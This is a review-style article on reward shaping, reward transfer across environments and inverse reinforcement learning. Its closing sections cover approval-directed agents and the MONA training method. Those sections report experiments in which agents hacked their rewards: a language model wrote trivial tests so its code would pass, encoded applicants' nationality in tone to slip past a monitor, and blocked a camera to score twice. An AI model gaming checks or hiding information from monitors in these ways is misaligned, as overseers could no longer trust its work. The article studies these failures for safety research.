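*Advice-based Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues) sets a stricter standard for knowledge from an earlier task, which should speed up learning when it fits the new task and not slow it down when it doesn't. Potential-based shaping meets only the first part of this standard, and only if the potentials are reasonably good.

Even a rough potential can speed up learning. Ng and colleagues used a grid in which a move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. They estimated the value of each position as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8. Both this estimate and one half as large sped up learning. Neither estimate depends on where the walls are, so a new wall doesn't require a new formula, although it can make the estimates less accurate.

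The gains are smaller in some harder tasks. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares ordinary bonuses with potential-based ones on a simulated humanoid robot. The potential-based ones made learning only marginally faster, but they were much less sensitive to the size of the bonus. This is useful after the environment changes, when nobody has yet retuned it.

### Learning the advice from earlier tasks

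A designer who doesn't know good potentials can have the agent learn them. Konidaris and Barto tested this with a rod that had to touch a target with its tip in a square space full of obstacles. Five beacons each sent out their own signal, which weakened with distance, and a sensor on the tip measured all five signals. The agent practised in small worlds of 10×10 or 15×15 units. After each world, it updated a simple formula that predicted a state's value from the five signals and discarded everything else it had learned. The test world was 40×40 units, with a different layout.

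In one experiment, one beacon always stood on the target and the other two were in random places. In another, three beacons formed a triangle around the target. In both, after practice in a single small world, the agent needed significantly fewer steps to find the target for the first time. The triangle led to better results because it gave richer information, even though it should have been harder to learn from. The advantage was largest in the first few attempts. After finding the target, the agent had to unlearn some overly optimistic estimates, so it took slightly longer to settle on a good route than an agent that started with low estimates everywhere.

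This is strong transfer across layouts, since no state in the test world had appeared in training. But the beacons kept their meaning, and the rod's movements had the same effects. If the first beacon were moved from the target to a far corner, the same formula would draw the rod to that corner. Konidaris and Barto acknowledge that an unlucky set of training tasks could make an agent perform worse than an untrained one, though they don't expect the difference to be large. Konidaris, Scheidwasser and Barto (2012), in *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Shared Features*, develop the idea into a general framework in which transfer depends on features that related tasks share.

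Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, go further and train the agent on a learned "intrinsic" reward instead of the "extrinsic" reward that defines the task. Their method trains many agents from scratch, each for a "lifetime" of many episodes, and adjusts the intrinsic reward so that they collect more extrinsic reward over that lifetime. A neural network computes the intrinsic reward from the agent's whole history, including its extrinsic rewards, so the intrinsic reward can change in response to what the agent has found.

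For the transfer tests they used a room with three objects, whose values changed from one lifetime to the next. A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The learned reward encouraged agents to try A and C in the first few episodes and then return to the better one, and it discouraged visits to B throughout. Zheng and colleagues then gave it to three new kinds of agent:

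- agents whose left and right, and up and down, were reversed;
- agents with four additional diagonal moves;
- agents that used Q-learning, although the reward came from training a different type of learner.

The learned reward helped in all three cases. Two methods that transfer a policy, MAML and RL², did badly with the reversed controls, and there was no clear way to apply them to the other two cases. But when the controls stayed the same, RL² did better than the learned reward, because its agents had already learned to move around the room and didn't start from a random policy.

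The learned reward kept working when the controls were reversed because it depended on how the agent's state changed, whatever command caused the change. It therefore adapted to new dynamics in the same way as a freshly computed bonus. The shaping theorem doesn't apply to it, though, because the agent no longer trains on the task's own reward. If B became the most valuable object, the learned reward would probably still steer agents away from it, since B was never worth visiting in the lifetimes from which the reward was learned.

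Such a reward can even contain strategy about when to switch objects. In another experiment, the values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes. The learned reward became negative a few episodes before each swap, which made the agent less committed to the object it was visiting and quicker to switch. Because this reward is fitted to the timing of the swaps, it could disrupt a good policy for no reason if that timing changed.

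### Advice about actions

People often give advice about actions, such as "turn left here", which doesn't fit a potential that depends only on the state. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended shaping to cover it. The potential now depends on the state and the action, and the bonus is

F = γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a)

where a′ is the action the agent takes next. This shifts each action value by its own potential, so the learned values are Q*(s,a) − Φ(s,a) and their order can change. To correct for this, the agent adds Φ(s,a) back when it chooses an action.

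On the map, suppose the advice gives the move from A to G a potential of 10 and every other move a potential of 0. After the wall goes up, a push is worth −5 and going back to S is worth −4. The agent learns −15 for the push, adds the 10 back to get −5, and so prefers to return to S. The advice is a table of states and actions, like the stored scores that kept the agent at the wall. But it does no lasting harm, because the potentials cancel along whatever path the agent takes, except for one, which the choice rule removes by adding it back.

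In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues tried to make the method work for any advice that people can express as a reward, such as a point for every move to the right. Their agent reverses the sign of the advice reward, learns a second set of values from it, and uses these values as a changing potential. They claimed that if the potential starts at 0, the agent can ignore the correction and take the action with the highest learned value.

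*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) identifies an error in the proof. From any time *t* onwards, the discounted bonuses add up to −Φₜ(s,a), where Φₜ is the potential at that time. The original proof used the potential at the start, which is right only for the agent's first step. Once the agent has learned something, the potential is no longer 0, and ignoring it can lead to the wrong policy.

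They showed this in a grid of four squares, where an adviser rewarded every move away from the goal. The agent never settled on the shortest path, even when they increased its initial rate of random exploration from 10% to 50%. Adding the current potential back fixed the problem, but the agent then learned more slowly with good advice than with none. As the agent learns from good advice, the reversed values become more and more negative. The correction therefore subtracts more from an advised action than the earlier bonuses had added, which discourages the agent from taking it.

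Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), does not change the reward. The agent learns one set of action values from the true reward and another from the advice, and adds them only when choosing an action. The weight on the advice starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0, after which the agent acts only on the values learned from the true reward. PIES is similar to Knox and Stone's method of adding predicted approval to the action values when the agent chooses an action, but it also counts the approval that an action will lead to later. An agent using PIES found the shortest path in the small grid despite the bad adviser. With good advice, it learned faster than an agent without advice on a 20×20 grid and in a task of balancing a pole on a cart. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, accepts the correction and describes PIES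 as converging to an optimal policy under the method's stated conditions, even when the advice is misleading.

It is hard to decide how fast the weight should fall. In the small grid, Behboudian and colleagues removed bad advice over 5 episodes and good advice over 50, because these settings gave the best results. After the environment changes, people may not know whether the advice is good or bad. If the weight reached 0 before the change, the advice does no harm, but it doesn't help with relearning either unless somebody raises the weight again.

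### Rewards for limited agents

Potential-based shaping is designed not to change which policy is best. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that a designer should sometimes change the best policy. An agent with limited foresight, memory or perception may be unable to carry out the policy that is best for the designer's goal, and may achieve more of that goal by pursuing a different one. The right substitute goal depends on the agent's limits, so this is strategy feedback written for a particular learner.

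In Sorg and colleagues' first experiment, a simulated bird looked for worms in three dead-end corridors. It could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. When the worm was further away than that, every action looked equally good and the bird wandered at random. Sorg and colleagues added a bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently, and chose the best weights separately for each planning depth. The bonus helped at intermediate depths, and in some cases the bird did as well as one that planned two steps further ahead without it. At a depth of eight or more, the bird could always plan its way to the worm, and no added reward could improve its results.

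In the second experiment, the bird could plan without limit but could see the worm only when standing on the same square. When rewarded only for eating, it ate almost nothing and did far worse than a bird that moved at random. With the best novelty bonus (weights of 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for novelty), it ate 0.0745 worms per step, compared with 0.1153 for an agent that kept track of where the worm could be.

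A shaping bonus whose potential depended on what this bird could see would not have solved its problem. The bird had already found the best policy for its faulty model of the world, and by the shaping theorem the bonus would have left that policy unchanged. Shaping can make up for short foresight or slow learning, because more planning or practice would lead to the same policy anyway. Making up for missing information can require a reward that changes the policy, and that reward can become harmful once the agent has the information.

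For example, the second bird's reward would poorly suit a bird that could see the worm. The reward weights novelty almost seven times as heavily as eating, so a bird that could see the worm could earn more reward by detouring through squares it had not visited recently. Sorg and colleagues did not test old rewards on improved agents, but they expect added rewards to become less useful as an agent's limits disappear, and an agent without limits to need none.

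The experiments kept the agent, a bird, the same and changed its environment. In one world, the bird could not tell two dark squares apart. In the other, a fan blew it away from the worm, an effect its model of the world could not represent. The added reward penalised places where the model's recent predictions had been wrong and gave a small bonus for actions the bird had rarely tried. The table shows the worms eaten per step.

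| Reward | Dark room | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best reward for the dark room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best reward for the fan | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Near-optimal behaviour | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

Each reward worked almost as well in the other world as in its own. The bird's model made bad predictions at both obstacles, and the bird could walk around them, so "avoid places you predict badly" was good advice in both worlds. A penalty for entering the middle of the room would have been much less general. As Sorg and colleagues say, the evidence is preliminary, since it comes from two similar small worlds.

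This penalty also adapts to the agent better than the novelty bonus does. If someone gave the bird a sensor that worked in the dark, its predictions there would improve and the penalty would shrink. But the bird updates its record of errors only when it enters the room, and it has learned from the penalty to stay out. The bonus for rarely tried actions might draw it back, but that bonus fades with experience.

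A designer can also keep adjusting the reward as the agent learns. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, developed a method that changes the reward in small steps during the agent's lifetime to better serve the designer's goal. This could help when an agent's limits change gradually, but the designer still has to measure how well the agent achieves the original goal.

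## The view that transfer depends on the variety of environments

People who can't state a goal can still show an agent what to do, correct it, or tell it which of two routes they prefer. On this view, all such strategy feedback is evidence about a goal, and it often fails to carry over because all of it came from one environment. More feedback from the same environment wouldn't help, just as it wouldn't with the expert who always pressed button *a*.

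### What one environment leaves open

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which rewards an observer can't tell apart even when they know the dynamics and the exact probability of each of the expert's actions. For the two standard models of a slightly random expert, two rewards predict the same behaviour if and only if they differ by a combination of potential-based shaping and S′-redistribution, where S′ is the next state.

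S′-redistribution shifts reward among the places an action can lead to, while keeping the action's expected reward the same. Suppose a move ends in a ditch one time in four. Adding 3 to the reward for landing in the ditch and subtracting 1 from the reward for landing anywhere else leaves the expected reward unchanged. If an action never leads to a particular place, the reward for landing there can be any number.

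Neither shaping nor redistribution matters while the agent stays in the environment where the expert acted, because all the rewards that fit rank every policy in the same order. Shaping is also harmless in other environments if the agent computes it from the state it actually reaches. Redistribution causes the trouble, as in the table of old advantages. Each entry in the table is a move's average, over the old landings, of a safe reward, which is the true reward plus freshly computed shaping. Before the wall went up on the five-place map, a move from A towards G never ended back in A, so the expert's behaviour could not reveal the reward for that outcome. A score of 0 therefore fits as well as the correct −1.

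Skalse and Abate's Theorem 52 shows that this limit is general. For any two different dynamics, there are two rewards that produce the same behaviour under the first but have different optimal policies under the second, so no amount of observation under the first dynamics can distinguish them. The theorem covers any model of the expert in which redistribution leaves the behaviour unchanged, which includes all the standard models.

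Their example is a slippery grid, where an agent that moves right lands directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. One reward function could give 1 for each of these landings. Another could give −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal landing. Both average 1, so the agent moves right either way. If the floor then dries and every move goes straight, the first function still gives 1 for moving right, but the second now gives −1.

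A further theorem shows that the worst-case error reaches its maximum even if the dynamics change only slightly and in only one state. The proof allows rewards of any size, which makes the result less alarming. Suppose a move goes wrong once in a thousand tries before the change and twice in a thousand after it. Redistribution can shift the move's expected reward after the change by 1 only if it alters the reward for the mishap by about 1,000. An observer who knows that no outcome matters that much can rule out such rewards. Skalse and Abate prove similar results for a change in the discount factor, where their example also needs a large hidden reward if the change is small.

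### What a second environment adds

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study experts who share a reward but act in different environments. They assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action. A single expert with policy π₁ then leaves the reward open in the following way:

r(s,a) = λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[v₁(s′)]

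Here λ is the weight of the expert's bonus for unpredictability, and E₁ averages over the next states under the first dynamics. The observer knows everything on the right except v₁, which has one unknown number for each state. Any choice of these numbers gives a reward that explains the expert's behavior perfectly.

A second expert gives another equation of the same form, with its own policy π₂ and values v₂. Since both experts have the same reward, the two right-hand sides must be equal for every state and action:

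λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[v₁(s′)] = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[v₂(s′)]

These are linear equations with 2|S| unknowns, where |S| is the number of states. One degree of freedom always remains, because adding a constant to every reward changes nobody's behaviour here. The reward is therefore known up to a constant exactly when the rank of the equations, which is the number of independent ones, is 2|S| − 1. The matrix to check has one row of blocks for each action *a*:

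(I − γ₁T₁ₐ  I − γ₂T₂ₐ)

I is the identity matrix, and T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ contain the transition probabilities for that action. Since the matrix depends only on the dynamics and discount factors, anyone who knows these can check the condition before collecting demonstrations.

The five-place map shows which candidate rewards a second environment can and can't rule out. An expert goes S→A→G before the wall between A and G goes up, and S→B→C→G afterwards. A candidate reward fits only if the expert's route has the highest available total in both environments. The table shows undiscounted totals.

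| Candidate reward | Before the wall: expert's total / best total | After the wall: expert's total / best total |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, −1 per step | −2 / −2 | −3 / −3 |
| Old advantages | 0 / 0 | −1 / 0 |
| True reward, plus 2 for the move from B to C and minus 2 for any move out of C | −2 / −2 | −3 / −3 |

The old advantages fit the expert's first walk but not the second. If they were the expert's reward, the expert would have stayed at A after the change and pushed at the wall for a total of 0. Watching the expert both before and after the change therefore rules out the old advantages as its reward.

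The last candidate in the table is also false, but it is consistent with both observations. The penalty for leaving always cancels the extra 2 for moving to C. But if a new wall blocks the move from B to C, each push against the wall earns +1, and an agent trained on this reward will push there forever.

Rolland and colleagues' condition requires a rank of 9 for five places, but these two environments reach only 6, assuming that future rewards are discounted and the agent stays at G once it arrives. The first expert leaves five numbers undetermined, and the wall settles only one of them, by forcing the hidden potential to be equal at A and G. To determine the reward up to a constant, an observer would need to see how the expert responds to four separate walls, for example on the moves from A to G, S to A, S to B and B to C. The expert must also be slightly random, so that its action probabilities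 show how much worse the other moves are.

The requirement is weaker for an agent that will face only one known new environment. Rolland and colleagues prove that a reward learned from two experts is certain to work in a third environment if and only if watching an expert there would not narrow down the reward any further. On the map, an observer who has seen the route from A to G both open and blocked can predict what the expert would do if a door there opened on only some attempts. Any false potential that fits both cases has the same value at A and G, so its effect is the same whether a push leads to A or G. The observer still can't predict what the expert would do about a wall between B and C.

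An observer can also determine the reward up to a constant by seeing the expert at two known discount factors, or levels of patience, while the dynamics stay fixed. This requires a condition on how the destinations of different actions vary, which is also the condition for recovering a state-only reward from a single expert. The five-place map meets it, so two known discount factors would be enough to determine the reward there without any walls. In practice, an observer rarely knows even one discount factor exactly.

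Rolland and colleagues confirmed the rank condition on 100 randomly generated tasks with 18 states and five actions. They also recovered the reward in a 100-square grid from two experts whose moves went wrong at different rates. But they proved that no number of experts is enough to recover the reward if the state includes something, like the weather, that affects the agent but is outside its control. A liking for sunny days changes none of the agent's choices, so those choices can't reveal it. For the same reason, this ambiguity does no harm unless the agent gains some control over the weather.

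Their experiments support this. In a windy grid with 400 states, the reward remained ambiguous no matter how many experts they added, but the reward learned from four experts under different wind patterns produced optimal behaviour under new patterns. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, the rank was 552, below the 799 needed for full identification, yet the learned reward still predicted the firm's behaviour when economic shocks became much larger.

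These results rely heavily on the assumption that rewards depend only on the state and action, because it rules out redistribution from the start. If the reward can also depend on where a move ends, each environment reveals only one average of the reward over that move's possible destinations. With fewer environments than states, some redistribution leaves all these averages unchanged, so no expert's behaviour can reveal it. Two environments are therefore far too few in the general case.

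### When the experts are only nearly optimal

A rank condition is either met or not met, even if two environments are almost identical. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this is a problem in practice because an observer with a limited number of demonstrations doesn't know the experts' exact policies and can only look for a reward under which the experts seem nearly optimal.

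Their example has two states, 0 and 1, and the true reward is 1 for each step spent in state 1. In the first environment, the agent lands in state 0 three times in four, whatever it does. In the second, it lands there one time in four, except that one action taken in state 0 slightly raises that chance. The rank condition holds however small the increase is. But the actions barely affect where the agent lands, so the true reward with its sign reversed fits the first expert perfectly and the second almost perfectly. In a third environment, where an agent in state 1 can choose whether to stay, an agent trained on the reversed reward tends to leave.

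Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different the environments are. The rewards that one expert's behaviour can't reveal form a subspace, like a line or a plane, in the space of all rewards. The angles between two such subspaces show how well a pair of environments separates the candidate rewards. The smallest angle is always 0 because both subspaces contain the constant rewards, so the useful measure is the second smallest, θ₂.

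Suppose two experts are each within ε̂ of optimal for the learned reward. An agent trained on that reward under any dynamics then falls short of optimal by at most

ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2))

The constants η and σ depend on the bonus for unpredictability and on the task. If ε̂ is exactly 0, any θ₂ above 0 is enough, which is the rank condition. With real data, halving a small θ₂ roughly quadruples the bound. The result also applies to more than two experts, using the pair of environments with the largest θ₂.

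A second guarantee needs only one expert but covers only small changes. The loss in the new environment is at most

(2/η) · max(2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θ_max)

Here θ_max is the largest angle between the old and new dynamics, and D is the greatest distance between any two rewards that the learner considers possible. This result is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result that even a tiny change allows the largest possible error, because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit the size of the rewards and exclude redistribution. But a wall doesn't count as a small change, since it completely changes the outcome of one move.

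The guarantees can be very weak in practice. With the most common bonus for unpredictability, the bound for two experts includes the factor |A|^(2+H) · exp(2RH/τ), where |A| is the number of actions, H = 1/(1−γ), R is the largest reward and τ is the weight of the bonus. For two actions, γ = 0.9 and R = τ = 1, this factor is about two trillion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and say they are worst-case values. The factor also grows as the expert becomes less random, so a very consistent expert is harder to learn from.

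Their experiments were more encouraging. They learned a reward from two experts in a grid, one with a north wind and one with an east wind, using between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each. They then tested it with a south wind, and with no wind but the controls switched round. Stronger winds made the two training environments more different, and the learned reward transferred better in both tests. This supports using the angle to help choose environments, even if the bound itself is too loose to use.

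### Choosing the feedback and the environments

Demonstrations are only one kind of evidence. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, compare them with three others:

- comparisons, where the teacher says which of two routes is better;
- corrections, where the teacher improves on a route that the agent took;
- stops, where the teacher halts the agent partway.

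They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as distance to the goal and contact with lava. If the teacher makes no mistakes, each piece of feedback means that one route's reward is at least as high as another's, which rules out any weights that would reverse the order. A single demonstration rules out the most weights, because it means that the route shown is at least as good as every alternative from the same starting point.

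In one small grid, five demonstrations narrowed the range of possible weights the most, followed by five comparisons, five corrections and five stops. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed it the most, because they can rank any two routes, including two bad ones. Demonstrations never show which of two bad routes is worse, and this matters once a change has removed the good routes.

Even unlimited feedback can leave the reward weights ambiguous if it all comes from one environment. Larian and colleagues prove that this happens whenever some combination of features is the same for all routes in that environment but can differ between routes in another. For example, an agent can't learn how bad lava is from feedback in a building without lava. In their example, two grids have the same features and reward but different layouts. An agent can learn everything from feedback in one layout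 that it could learn in the other, and more, so a teacher who picks the less informative layout can't make up for it with more feedback.

Their algorithm, HSCOT, first picks environments that together make every available distinction possible, then picks feedback that covers those distinctions. They tested it on two kinds of grid world, one with lava, with 40 layouts for teaching and 10 held out. HSCOT's rewards led to no loss on the held-out layouts of the plain grid and almost none on those with lava. Feedback picked at random with the same budget did worse throughout. HSCOT used only slightly fewer environments, for example 4.3 instead of 5.2 for demonstrations in the plain grid, so the number of environments can't explain much of the difference. Because the baseline picked both its environments and its feedback at random, it is hard to tell how much each choice mattered.

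HSCOT also needs a teacher who already knows the true reward and the dynamics of every training environment. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) do not require knowledge of the reward. Their learner instead chooses where to ask an expert for the next demonstration. This makes sense when rearranging the environment is cheap but hiring the expert is expensive, as can be the case in a robotics laboratory.

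The learner starts by visiting each available environment in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then works out how strongly the best policy in each environment depends on parts of the reward that are still uncertain. It requests the next demonstration in the environment where this dependence is greatest, updates its estimate and repeats.

Villin and colleagues prove that after this initial phase, the worst loss across the available environments shrinks in proportion to 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of rounds of demonstrations. The rate doesn't depend on how many environments there are, although the length of the initial phase does. For an environment outside the set, the bound has an extra term for aspects of the reward that none of the available environments can reveal. More demonstrations don't reduce that term, so someone still has to supply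 a varied enough set of environments at the start.

Their first experiments used randomly generated tasks with 20 states and five actions. In each run, the learner had ten environments and 100 demonstrations, and the researchers tested its reward in 1,000 new environments. In one kind of training set, all the environments differed from each other to a similar degree, while in another the differences were uneven. The table shows the worst loss in the new environments, multiplied by 100.

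| Method | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after an initial phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier environment-design method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL, imitation in one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| Behaviour copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
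| RIME, one policy trained to be robust | 4.91 | 24.47 |

A reward learned in one environment did worse than copying the expert's behaviour in that environment. This is strong evidence against assuming that a learned reward will automatically transfer. When the differences between environments were similar, visiting all ten in turn removed most of the loss. When the differences were uneven, visiting them in turn was barely better than copying behaviour from one environment, and choosing which environment to query helped much more. The active learner then often queried the environment least like the others. When all the environments revealed the same information, every method did about equally well.

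The largest saving came in a set of 100 random mazes, each with 49 squares and three possible goals. Active choice from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as visiting the mazes in turn did with 100. This version skips the initial phase, so the proof doesn't cover it. The version with an initial phase, which used a third of the budget, caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The theory also guarantees an advantage over taking turns only when there are more environments than independent aspects of the reward to learn. The random tasks had ten environments and many more aspects than that, so the theory doesn't explain the gain measured there.

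The active learner often chose mazes with no solution. If the expert can't reach any of the goals and wanders at random, the learner can conclude that all the reachable squares are worth the same. Likewise, an expert's response to a blocked route can be worth recording even if the expert never reaches a goal.

### What the learner must know about the expert

All these results depend on the learner having the right features. Knowing the features can make the reward much easier to determine. In Rolland and colleagues' investment model, two experts were enough to determine the reward exactly when the learner knew that it was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and new investment, but not when the reward could be arbitrary. However, the learner can go wrong if a feature that matters is missing. If the list for a delivery robot doesn't include noise, the learner may attribute the expert's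 detour around a hospital to distance or road surface, and it will then choose badly where those features no longer go together with noise. Villin and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by using basic indicators of states and actions as features, which is practical only in small environments.

The learner also needs a good model of how the expert makes mistakes. Skalse and Abate show that, for a standard model of a slightly random expert, a learner can misjudge how random the expert is and still recover the right ranking of policies, but any other error about the expert's behaviour could make the ranking wrong. A learner that needs only the optimal policy can recover it if the expert takes every action sometimes and the best one most often. Both results apply only to the original environment, so they don't guarantee transfer. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, and Villin and colleagues,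 extend their transfer guarantees to imperfect experts by adding an error term that grows with the expert's mistakes. None of the experiments described here used human experts, whose mistakes may be systematic.

It also matters whether the learner knows the dynamics that the expert faced. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, study a learner that wrongly assumes they are the same as its own. On the map, such a learner wouldn't know about the expert's wall. It would see the expert take the long way round and could conclude that the expert dislikes A. Viano and colleagues bound the resulting loss by

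γ · R_max · d / (1−γ)²

where R_max is the size of the largest reward and d measures the difference between the two dynamics, from 0 to 2. At γ = 0.9, the multiplier on R_max · d is 90. For a wall, d is 2, so the bound is 180 · R_max. The difference between any two returns can't exceed 20 · R_max, so the bound gives no protection in this case.

They train a policy to cope with a range of possible dynamics and restrict themselves to state-only rewards. Rolland and colleagues' approach doesn't need this restriction, so it can recover a real preference about actions if the environments are varied enough and the learner knows their dynamics.

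The expert must also know the new dynamics. Suppose the wall between A and G is up, but the expert hasn't noticed. It walks to A and keeps pushing, which are the best actions according to the old advantages. If the learner assumes the expert knows about the wall, the old advantages explain the behaviour perfectly in both environments, while the true reward makes the expert look irrational. The second environment should have ruled out the stored table, but it now seems to confirm it. Human trainers can also have mistaken beliefs about the dynamics.

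Rolland and colleagues suggest that an observer could watch one expert in an environment that changes over time, instead of several experts in different places. This works only if the expert adapts to each change, so the observer should leave out what the expert did before it discovered the change, or model what the expert believed at the time.

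## The view that approving actions is safer than rewarding outcomes

Learning from several environments turns strategy feedback into a goal that an agent can pursue anywhere. Some researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, would rather not give an agent such a goal. If the goal is slightly wrong, a capable agent may reach it in ways that nobody wanted. They prefer an agent that takes actions a person approves of, even if it achieves less and adapts less well to change.

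### Agents that act on approval

In 2014, Paul Christiano's *Approval directed agents* proposed an agent called Arthur, overseen by a person called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Because the ratings are hypothetical, Hugh can oversee many agents at once.

At the wall on the five-place map, Arthur would predict what Hugh would think of pushing at it, rather than look up an old score in a table. Christiano sees this as an advantage in unforeseen situations, since nobody has to decide in advance what the agent should do in them. But Arthur's predictions have to be accurate in places where Hugh has never rated anything.

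Christiano also expects such agents to "fail gracefully". If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur will do mediocre work, and people will soon notice. An agent with the wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the problem, because anyone who finds it will try to correct it.

The main drawback is that an action must look good to both Arthur and Hugh before Arthur takes it, so the less able of the two limits the quality of the decisions. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good. Christiano suggests several ways to raise this limit. Hugh could spend hours on a decision that Arthur makes in a second, use computers and assistants, or rate small decisions, such as which lines of play to explore. Arthur could also help Hugh become a better overseer for the next agent.

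The rating scale also matters, because good ratings, like advantages, have to reflect how bad each mistake is. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. If Hugh would instead give −1,000 for driving onto a bridge that collapses, the expected rating is about −9, so Arthur stays off the bridge.

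### Supervising the process

The research organisation Ought (2022) makes a broader case for supervising how a system works instead of the results it gets. Its examples include an AI adviser for business decisions. If the adviser were trained on outcomes, it would learn from the profits that followed its advice. If it were trained on process instead, it would learn to imitate decisions that looked good to a human supervisor after a thorough evaluation with AI tools, before the results were known.

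Ought gives two reasons to prefer the second adviser. Some results, such as the long-term effects of a vaccine, arrive too late to train on. And if training doesn't use a measure of outcomes, the system can't learn to game one. Ought argues that a capable enough system trained on outcomes will eventually compromise a sensor if that is easier than doing the work.

Process supervision requires people to divide a long task into short steps that make sense on their own. These steps can help when the environment changes, as long as people remember why they approved each one. Ought points out that engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope's deployment plan because they understood the plan and the parts, without having watched similar telescopes unfold. If the plan changes, they can check which of their reasons still hold, which they couldn't do if they had only a score.

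Ought also acknowledges that developers have an incentive to reward outcomes. They can almost always improve a measured result by training all the parts of a system together on it, but the parts then no longer have separate meanings that people can check. Computer vision and language processing both moved toward this kind of training.

### How MONA trains an agent

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a training method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", where myopic means short-sighted. It is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour its designers didn't want. It particularly targets hacks that take several steps, such as disabling a monitor and then cheating.

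Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy that maximises the reward for the current step plus the expected value of the next state:

r(s,a) + E[v(s′)]

MONA removes the second term and adds the overseer's approval:

r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)

Here r^I is the immediate reward, and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. In practice, the researchers split each training episode into single steps, so that a reward at one step doesn't reinforce the steps before it. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer.

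This is a greedy use of strategy feedback. If r^A is the next state's value under some policy π, the sum is Q^π(s,a), and the agent takes the action with the highest advantage over π. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this agent does at least as well as one that copies π. For example, on the five-place map, approval based on the wavering novice's values sends the agent through B. That route takes one step fewer than the novice's average, but one more than the best route.

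Another theorem shows that when a MONA agent chooses an action, it gains nothing from influencing later states or rewards, so training gives it no reason to prepare a trick that would earn reward later. It can still gain from a single bad step that earns a high score, such as writing code that recognises the expected tests and returns the answers that pass them. It could also gain by misleading the overseer about the step it is taking. The theorem covers only incentives, so an agent could still carry out a multi-step hack by accident or because of something it learned in earlier training.

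### The MONA experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks, using the same rewards for both. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A fixed copy of the same model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The code was rewarded for the share of those tests it passed, minus a penalty for length. The researchers prompted the model to program badly so that training had something to improve.

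After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's code did sort the list. Over ten runs of each method, the MONA agents earned less reward in training but did better on thorough tests that they had not written.

In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers generated the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

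The ordinary agent scored well above this limit without mentioning nationality. It described the finances of English applicants, who should be rejected according to the data, more negatively than those of Welsh applicants. A monitor that looked for references to nationality found almost none. When the researchers switched the nationality and left everything else the same, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored close to 0.4, and the switch did not change its score. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded references to nationality instead of penalising them. The ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone, so the penalty can't be why it did this.

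The third task, Camera Dropbox, was a small grid where the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. Each box earned 1 and each step cost 0.01, so the agent could earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. The approval came from the values of a policy that did the task as intended. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports rates from the released data:

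| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
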